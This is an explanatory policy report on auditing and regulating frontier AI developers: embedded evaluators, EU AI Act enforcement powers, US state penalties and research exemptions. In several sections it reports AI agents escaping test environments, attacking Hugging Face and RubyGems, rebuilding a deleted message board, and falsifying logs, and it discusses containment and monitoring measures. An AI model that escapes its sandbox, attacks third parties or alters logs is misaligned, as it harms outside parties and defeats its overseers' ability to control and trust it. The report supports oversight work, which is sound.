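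A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for an auditor and working for a company it audits. Under American law, an audit firm cannot audit a company for a year after a member of the audit team takes one of the company's top financial jobs. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, because an auditor may be lenient with a future or former employer.

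Staff moves between an auditor and its supervisor also need limits. The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of its regulator, the PCAOB, and used leaked information to learn which of its audits the inspectors planned to review. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. In AI, long cooling-off periods would make hiring harder, because few people have the necessary skills and most of them have worked with or for a big developer. A one-year restriction covering only the company involved would probably be more practical than an industry-wide ban.

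Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. A developer might sue over a critical report, or claim that a tester broke its terms of service by attacking the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour that legally protects good-faith audits and safety research, but only for people who follow established practices. Without that condition, a careless auditor could approve a dangerous model and avoid liability.

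American securities law offers a useful model for handling serious findings. If an auditor finds a significant illegal act and the company does not deal with it, the auditor must report this to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send its report directly to the SEC, and nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what the report says. Illinois's AI law has no comparable procedure. An auditor who learned that Larkfield was hiding a dangerous model could write this in the audit report, but the law gives the auditor no protected way to report it directly to the Attorney General.

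### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give an outside team continuous access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the arrangement, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the promised access as permanent.

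The technical case for embedded evaluators is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who visits just before release also sees little of how a company monitors its own agents or responds to warnings. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if the idea were adopted.

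Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner a week after the essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their failures and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

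Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

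In October, six people from METR moved into Anthropic's offices. The company gave them equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's paid work seems to conflict with the rule against dependence, unless the payments are too small to matter to Accenture.

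### Publication and redaction rights

METR's terms improved during the autumn. On 20 October it published a review that it had agreed to before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, although it did neither. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report.

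| | Earlier terms | Newer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Employee-like access for the embedded team |
| Can Anthropic stop publication? | Yes | No |
| What can Anthropic redact? | Anything | Non-public information |
| What can METR say about redactions? | It disclosed that there were none | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether important findings depended on the missing material |

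The most important change is the loss of the veto, reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). A company with a veto can suppress a bad review, and the public may never learn that it existed. If the company can only redact the review, readers at least know that it took place and can ask what is missing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, gives some evidence that the newer terms allow real disagreement. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it was plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. A company with full control over publication might have preferred to withhold the second conclusion.

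Redaction rights can still affect a report in ways that readers can't see. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot exercise with several companies, METR acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting details and that this hadn't changed its public statement about redactions. METR also said that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure to stay on good terms with companies even when no fee is at stake.

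### Objections to embedding

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

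The October terms partly address this. The rule against holding shares removes one financial conflict, and with the veto gone, METR can publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, so METR is not the only outsider checking its work. But sharing an office will probably strengthen the social ties, and six people cannot monitor everything at a large developer.

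Gyges is right about authority. Bank supervisors have a legal right to stay in a bank that wants them to leave, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access, and the main deterrent is the likely damage to its reputation. Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking why the AI industry should police itself at all and noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

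Access also cannot make up for poor methods. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. But embedding evaluators meets Maurice Chiodo's demand that auditors get access to people as well as documents. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers may hear about a skipped test long before anyone records it.

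A law could keep these advantages and fix the weakest parts of the arrangement. A regulator could approve the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and require companies to get its consent before ending their access. The evaluators could send their unredacted report to the regulator and the company on the same day, and the company could keep a limited right to redact the public version. Rotating individual evaluators every few years would reduce the social ties, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

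## Investigations, orders and penalties

An embedded evaluator who finds that a developer skipped a safety test can report it, but only a regulator or a court can force the developer to run the test. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the widest powers of this kind, while American states mostly have to sue.

### The stages of an EU case

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

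| Stage | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information so far is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
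| Request for corrective measures | 93 | Tell the developer to comply with certain duties or reduce a risk | Before asking for risk reduction, the Commission must have found serious and substantiated concerns in an evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Tell the developer to limit sales of the model, take it off the market or recall it | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
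| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 93 speaks of "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

Suppose the Commission suspects that Larkfield, the invented developer, did not test a model's hacking ability thoroughly enough. The Commission would start by asking for the logs, the time limits and the list of tools. Larkfield could be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

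If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists the access the Commission can demand. This includes the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for access to everything that Larkfield's employees can reach. It can also make Larkfield turn off any logging that would record its tests, so that the company can't learn the questions. METR had much less access when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

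When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but a strict reading would exclude much of the field, since most specialists in testing frontier models work with the companies that build them.

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* points out that the Commission has narrower powers under the AI Act than under the Digital Services Act. Articles 91 to 93 do not give officials the right to search a developer's offices. Officials could read Larkfield's logs and test its model but might never meet the engineer who knows that nobody trusts the network test.

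Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for a new safeguard against systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concerns. Oddly, the text does not set the same condition for asking a developer to withdraw a model, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for this harsher measure. Many cases may end earlier, because a developer can offer commitments and the Commission can make them binding. If Larkfield broke its commitments, or had misled the Commission to get them accepted, the Commission could reopen the case.

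The Commission can impose a fine only through formal proceedings. Larkfield would receive the Commission's preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could read the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

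Such cases can be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. A frontier model would be long out of date after two years. But the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission block a model before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

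### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The Commission first used its powers in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, who leads its technology policy, told Euractiv on 26 August that it had sent its first requests for information that week. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

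Other reports combined the two groups. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission publicly confirmed the number on 1 September, and a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Euractiv's account is more detailed and comes from an interview with Virkkunen, so the safety questions probably went to far fewer than 30 companies. The Commission did not name any of the companies. Virkkunen said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

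On 9 October she told the Commission's scientific advisers that the questions covered whether models ran in environments they could not escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Confirmed by the Commission | Reported by the press |
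|---|---|---|
| Requests to the two companies | It sent requests to both and has received replies | The requests went out in October and concerned the summer's breaches; the companies had earlier supplied documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient |
| Formal proceedings | It has "only sent requests for information" | Proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027 |

The Commission's statement comes from a spokesperson Stanciuc quoted on 6 December. "Investigation" in the headlines is therefore fair in the ordinary sense, but both cases were still at the first legal stage.

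Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The companies have at least three possible defences. They could claim the Act's research exemption because the agents escaped during testing. They could also argue that the intrusions they disclosed in July took place before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected. Finally, the companies could dispute fault. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the Commission would have to show that the company was at least negligent.

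The Commission could demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents and was on sale, but it might struggle to get access to the internal model that ran the rest, because OpenAI never put it on the market. Ordering a withdrawal from the market would achieve little, since most of the agents ran on a model that was never there. The danger came from the way OpenAI ran its tests, so the most useful remedy would be a binding commitment to isolate test environments properly and keep logs that agents cannot alter.

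### What the states can do

The three American laws give officials a smaller set of tools.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power in the AI law to test a model | None | None | None, but developers need a yearly audit from 2028 |
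| Power in the AI law to withdraw a model | None | None | None |

In Illinois, the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

The laws do not specify how to count violations. Suppose Larkfield promised in its safety framework to test every model before release and broke the promise 40 times in a year. If a court treated this as one violation, the maximum penalty in California would be $1 million. If each release counted separately, the maximum would be $40 million in California and $118 million in New York or Illinois, where repeat violations carry higher penalties.

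In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the Attorney General could take the complaint to court.

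States can also use older laws. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Only three states have passed frontier AI laws, so at least 12 of the 15 acted without one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by early September. He already had some leverage over the company because it signed a binding agreement when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, with security commitments that include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

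California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

SB 53 alone would be a weak basis for this allegation, because it does not require safeguards to be adequate. The state could win under that law if OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework, made a misleading statement or failed to report an incident, but the penalty would be capped at $1 million per violation. California's general law on unfair competition has a much lower cap of $2,500 per violation, but it also lets a judge issue an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests agents would matter far more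 than either penalty. The state might also be able to bring a claim under the 2025 agreement if it can show that OpenAI broke its commitments.

Both sides will have difficulty arguing foreseeability. The Medicare intrusion came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and looks like a warning, but OpenAI found it only in August. The state could answer that a company with proper monitoring would have noticed the intrusion in June. If a court accepted that argument, developers could not use their failure to check their own logs as a defense.

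### When a breach pays

From a purely financial point of view, a penalty deters a breach when:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose Larkfield has grown to $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. It expects a new model to raise sales by a tenth, and it could release the model a week early by skipping a test. Ignoring costs, it would gain about $96 million from the early release, which rounds to $100 million.

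| Penalty | Amount | Chance of paying needed to offset a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40 violations in California | $40 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40 violations in New York or Illinois | $118 million | 85% |
| EU fine at a tenth of the maximum | $150 million | 67% |
| EU fine at the 3% maximum | $1.5 billion | 6.7% |

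A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of Larkfield's sales and could not deter the breach on its own. The maximum EU fine could deter it if Larkfield put the chance of having to pay at about 7%.

That chance is hard to reach because the Commission has to discover the breach, prove it and defend the fine in court. If the chances of doing so are 20%, 60% and 80%, the combined chance is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 9.6%. This is enough to deter Larkfield if it expects the maximum fine, but far too low if it expects a tenth of the maximum. The Commission will probably impose the maximum rarely, because it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate.

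The fine is weaker still for a growing company, because the maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If Larkfield's turnover was $20 billion last year, the maximum falls to $600 million and the necessary chance rises to 17%.

The formula leaves out several costs that could be larger than the fine. Business customers might leave a developer that hid a failed test, and a court could order expensive changes. If a fifth of Larkfield's revenue came from the EU, a one-month ban there would cost it about $830 million in sales, so a 12% chance of a ban would offset the gain. But the formula may also understate the temptation, because a company that believes it is in a race to build the most powerful AI might value a week's lead at much more than a week's sales.

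The Commission had not fined a frontier developer by early December 2026, so there is no record of how these companies respond to its fines. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment. If the same is true of companies, a regulator with a limited budget should first spend it on staff who can find breaches, and ask lawmakers for larger fines later.

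### Matching the remedy to the breach

| Tool | When it fits | Example at Larkfield | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction order | The company can fix the fault and there is no immediate danger | Rerun the network test with proper tools and enough time | The company may comply only on paper |
| Fine | The breach was profitable, or the company ignored an order | Larkfield knowingly released a model without testing it | The fine may arrive years later |
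| Suspension | Serious harm may happen soon and the company can switch the model off | Criminals are using the model to attack hospitals | Innocent customers lose the service |
| Recall | Identifiable customers hold copies that they can return or disable | Larkfield installed a faulty model on clients' own servers | It fails if unknown people hold copies |
| Personal liability | An individual knowingly lied or hid a danger | A manager told staff to change the dates on test records | Staff may become afraid to admit honest mistakes |

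A regulator can combine these measures. In response to Larkfield's weak test, it might order a new test within 30 days, restrict the model's network tools until then, and impose a fine only if the company missed the deadline. A fine alone would leave the model on sale with its hacking ability still unknown.

Regulators should take particular care with suspensions. The Commerce Department's June order, aimed at foreign nationals, led Anthropic to cut off everyone, and China Daily (2026) reported that this affected users in Europe and elsewhere. The Commission had to work out the practical consequences for Europeans, and it warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Before suspending access for one group, a regulator should therefore check whether the company is technically able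 to limit the suspension to that group. It should also state what the company must do to get the suspension lifted.

The fines in Article 101 and the three state laws apply to companies. A manager who earned a bonus for an early launch may lose nothing when shareholders pay the fine three years later. American accounting law addresses this problem by making chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison. An AI law could require a senior manager to certify that the tests in a transparency report took place as described. The law should punish only deliberate falsehoods, because the same manager decides whether to report near misses, and the threat of prison for an error would discourage reporting them.

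### Why open-weight models cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. In EU law, withdrawing a product keeps it from reaching more customers, while recalling it means getting it back or disabling it. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can do both by switching it off, which ends every user's access.

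With an open-weight model, the developer can do only the first part, by deleting the files from its website and asking platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same. It cannot reach copies on private computers, which will keep working without the internet. Their owners can rename them, train away their safeguards and share them again. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them obeyed a request to delete it, 1,000 copies would remain, and a criminal group would need only one of them. Regulators face the same problem with a closed model after thieves have copied its weights.

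Regulators therefore have to make their most important decision about an open-weight model before its release. In the EU, they could use interim measures to block publication if there were early evidence of a breach and an urgent risk. The tests should also include a version that the testers have retrained to remove its safeguards, since some users will do the same. After release, officials can still reduce the harm by ordering companies to stop offering the model as a paid service, warning likely victims and helping them repair weaknesses, but these steps don't remove existing copies.

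### Staff and expertise

The unit that enforces the EU's rules for frontier models had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

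A rough estimate supports the think tank's concern. If half of the 36 staff work on routine filings and guidance, 18 remain for investigations. A serious case might occupy ten of them for a year, so the unit could hardly investigate OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. It also has to follow up on the questions it sent to dozens of other companies.

The Commission can get outside help from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the AI Office on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. However, most of the panel's members have academic jobs,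 and an investigation needs people who can spend months reading logs.

A regulator needs several kinds of specialist to investigate AI developers. Testers draw out what a model can do, and investigators detect when an agent has falsified a log. Biologists and security experts judge whether an ability is dangerous outside the laboratory. The regulator also needs its own security staff, because holding a developer's weights would make it a target for thieves. Lawyers turn the findings into a case that can survive an appeal.

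Specialists also know which questions to ask. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in an ability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model. An official unaware of this choice might think the second model was safer. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of such judgement calls, with each developer required to explain what it decided. This would cost little and make the answers to information requests easier to compare.

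Small mistakes about the technology can also weaken a legal case. The Pennsylvania announcement says OpenAI had "released" the model behind the Hugging Face attack, although most of the agents ran on an internal model. Many duties in AI law depend on whether a model is on the market, so a lawyer who made this mistake could sue under a provision that did not apply.

Government salary scales are a bigger obstacle to hiring than the total budget, because they cannot easily match what developers pay the same people. At roughly €150,000 per person, 160 staff would cost €24 million a year, less than 2% of the largest fine the Commission could impose on a developer with $50 billion in revenue. Regulators could offer specialists fixed terms of two or three years, followed by a cooling-off period, or borrow testers from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

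## Rules that reach research before a model is released

Many duties in AI law begin when a developer releases a model, but harm can occur earlier. Thieves can copy an unreleased model's weights, employees can misuse the model, and agents running on it can break out of a test and attack third parties. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Developers may also use a model internally long before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

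A law can instead tie duties to events before a model's release. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, starts training a model in January, lets its engineers use it from April, runs a large hacking exercise with it in May and releases it in September.

| Event that triggers the duty | Date at Larkfield | Example | What the duty misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | January | Notice to the European Commission of a run that will pass the EU's compute threshold | Dangerous models trained with less computing |
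| Internal deployment | April | California's confidential risk summaries | Theft before staff start using the model |
| A particular experiment | May | Federal approval for certain pathogen experiments; no frontier AI law has an equivalent | Dangers that nobody thought to put on the list |
| Release | September | Transparency report | Everything that happened in the previous eight months |

If a thief copied the weights in March, only a security duty that began with training would have applied in time.

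### The two research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions, in paragraphs 6 and 8 of *Article 2*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of either paragraph, so the older text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* is still accurate for both.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow. If Larkfield builds a general model and its scientists sometimes use it for biology research, the model does not qualify. Recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research.

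The Act does not define "scientific", so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product research. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, while improving the training methods for a company's next model would be product research.

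The analogy is helpful but has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is science on a huge scale, and EU data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery about how models work may also be used in a product a year later. Even so, a commercial developer's test of how well its own models can hack would fit Article 2(6) poorly.

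Article 2(8) is much broader. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, whether or not the purpose is scientific. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and exempt work must still comply with other EU law.

How long this exemption lasts depends on what "putting into service" means. The Act's definition includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". Pistillo, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore argues that the exemption ends when a company starts using a model internally. On this reading, the company puts a system into service when it gives staff a tool built on the model, and under Recital 97 the model itself then counts as being on the market.

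A developer could reasonably point out that Recital 97 also excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It could also reply that use by engineers in San Francisco is not obviously use "in the Union". Use by colleagues in a European office might be.

The exemptions may also favor large companies over academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers could be liable under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a model might therefore have duties that a large company avoids by keeping its model private.

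### Whether the exemption covers the 2026 incidents

The argument for the exemption is that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models, and the Act exempts testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

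Küsters reaches a similar conclusion about incident reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to developers whose models are on the market, but most of OpenAI's agents ran on a model that was not. He considers this a structural gap because the most demanding capability tests usually happen before release. Aviation has no such gap because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

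The Commission has a different view. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is sensible as policy but has little support in the Act's text, because Article 2(8) depends on the kind and timing of an activity and does not mention its effects.

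The exception for real-world testing might help, since the agents attacked a real company's systems. But according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the Act treats such testing as a planned, temporary exercise to collect data and check that a system meets the rules, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. The article adds that the Act never defines real-world conditions in general terms. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) describes the mechanism as a way to remove legal barriers and help products reach the market, so it would be odd to apply it to an escape that the developer was trying to prevent. The argument would be stronger if the testers had deliberately connected their agents to the internet.

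The best reply is that some of the models were already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, was publicly available in July, so OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" its release. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters, but that probably did not make it a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and everything the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model.

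If OpenAI built the internal model from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the exemption would have ended when the product was released. If the internal model came from a new run, that release would not have ended the exemption. The Commission could find out which is true with one question in an information request.

The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". The Act partly supports this reading because it requires developers to give notice of certain models before training is complete, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. But these duties do not clearly apply to a model that never becomes a product.

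The Commission has already treated at least one testing incident as reportable. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. Stanciuc reported in December that the Commission might also treat the summer incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

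The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A ruling on the OpenAI case would need to decide:

- whether the internal model was a separate model or a later version of one already on sale
- whether OpenAI had put it into service in the EU, for example by letting European staff use it for ordinary work
- whether an accidental escape can count as testing in real-world conditions
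- whether the duty to manage a released model's risks covers the developer's later tests of that model
- whether an effect on European customers is enough to bring a test conducted elsewhere under the Act

A cautious court could rule only on GPT-5.6 Sol and leave the question of unreleased models open. Lawmakers could fix the problem more directly by ending the exemption whenever a test affects an outsider's systems. Developers would then have to report the escape and correct its cause, but could still study whatever they liked.

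### Containment and security conditions

The mildest way to limit research is to regulate how developers conduct it. A law could require them to encrypt unreleased weights, run risky tests offline and store logs where agents cannot alter them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' internet access until a company fixes its safety problems.

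The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply a few rules before a model is released. Large developers would have to explain in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights and how they decide whether to use a model internally. The bill would also make any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

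These conditions leave researchers free to choose their subject, and good laboratories should be following most of them already. But the conditions are hard to make work. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but they communicated through a shared software repository. Küsters reports that after OpenAI deleted the agents' message board and closed the weaknesses behind it, a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. A rule that only required developers to isolate their agents would therefore achieve little. Inspectors would have to try to break out of the test environment themselves, and developers would have to stop a run after an escape until they understood the escape.

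Isolation also makes some tests less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web may perform worse without web access, so a developer could underestimate what the model can do. Storing a copy of part of the web on local machines would partly solve this problem, but it would cost money.

### Notice before large training runs

The EU's two-week notice for models that will pass its compute threshold can fall due before training starts. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips by then. The notice must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the calculation. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total in case it later passes the threshold.

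The United States had a similar rule until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Giving notice takes little effort and lets a regulator plan its questions before a model exists, but it does not stop a developer from going ahead. Larkfield could send the form after training has begun, and the form would not show whether Larkfield's security was good. A regulator with 36 staff may also do little with the information.

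### Licences

A licensing rule, unlike a notification rule, would let the regulator refuse permission. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) considered requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly before developing one. They pointed to aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where governments already require permission in advance because punishing a company after a disaster is not enough.

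A development licence and a release licence would have to depend on different evidence. Before training there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the company's security, staff, containment plans and record. This partly answers critics who say that nobody knows what evidence of safety a licence should require, because checking whether thieves could steal the weights is much easier than proving that a finished model is harmless.

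There are still substantial objections to licences. They would favour large companies and, if required only above a compute threshold, would miss dangerous models trained with less. Officials would also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful one.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, though people sometimes describe it as licensing. A programme at the Energy Department would evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

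The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. The Energy Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes nationalisation among its options for dealing with superintelligence. The main attraction is that the government would learn what tests can show before committing to a licence. But the ban applies only to deployment, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model internally while the government studied it.

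### Bans and pauses

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest limits. Their bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal body set rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

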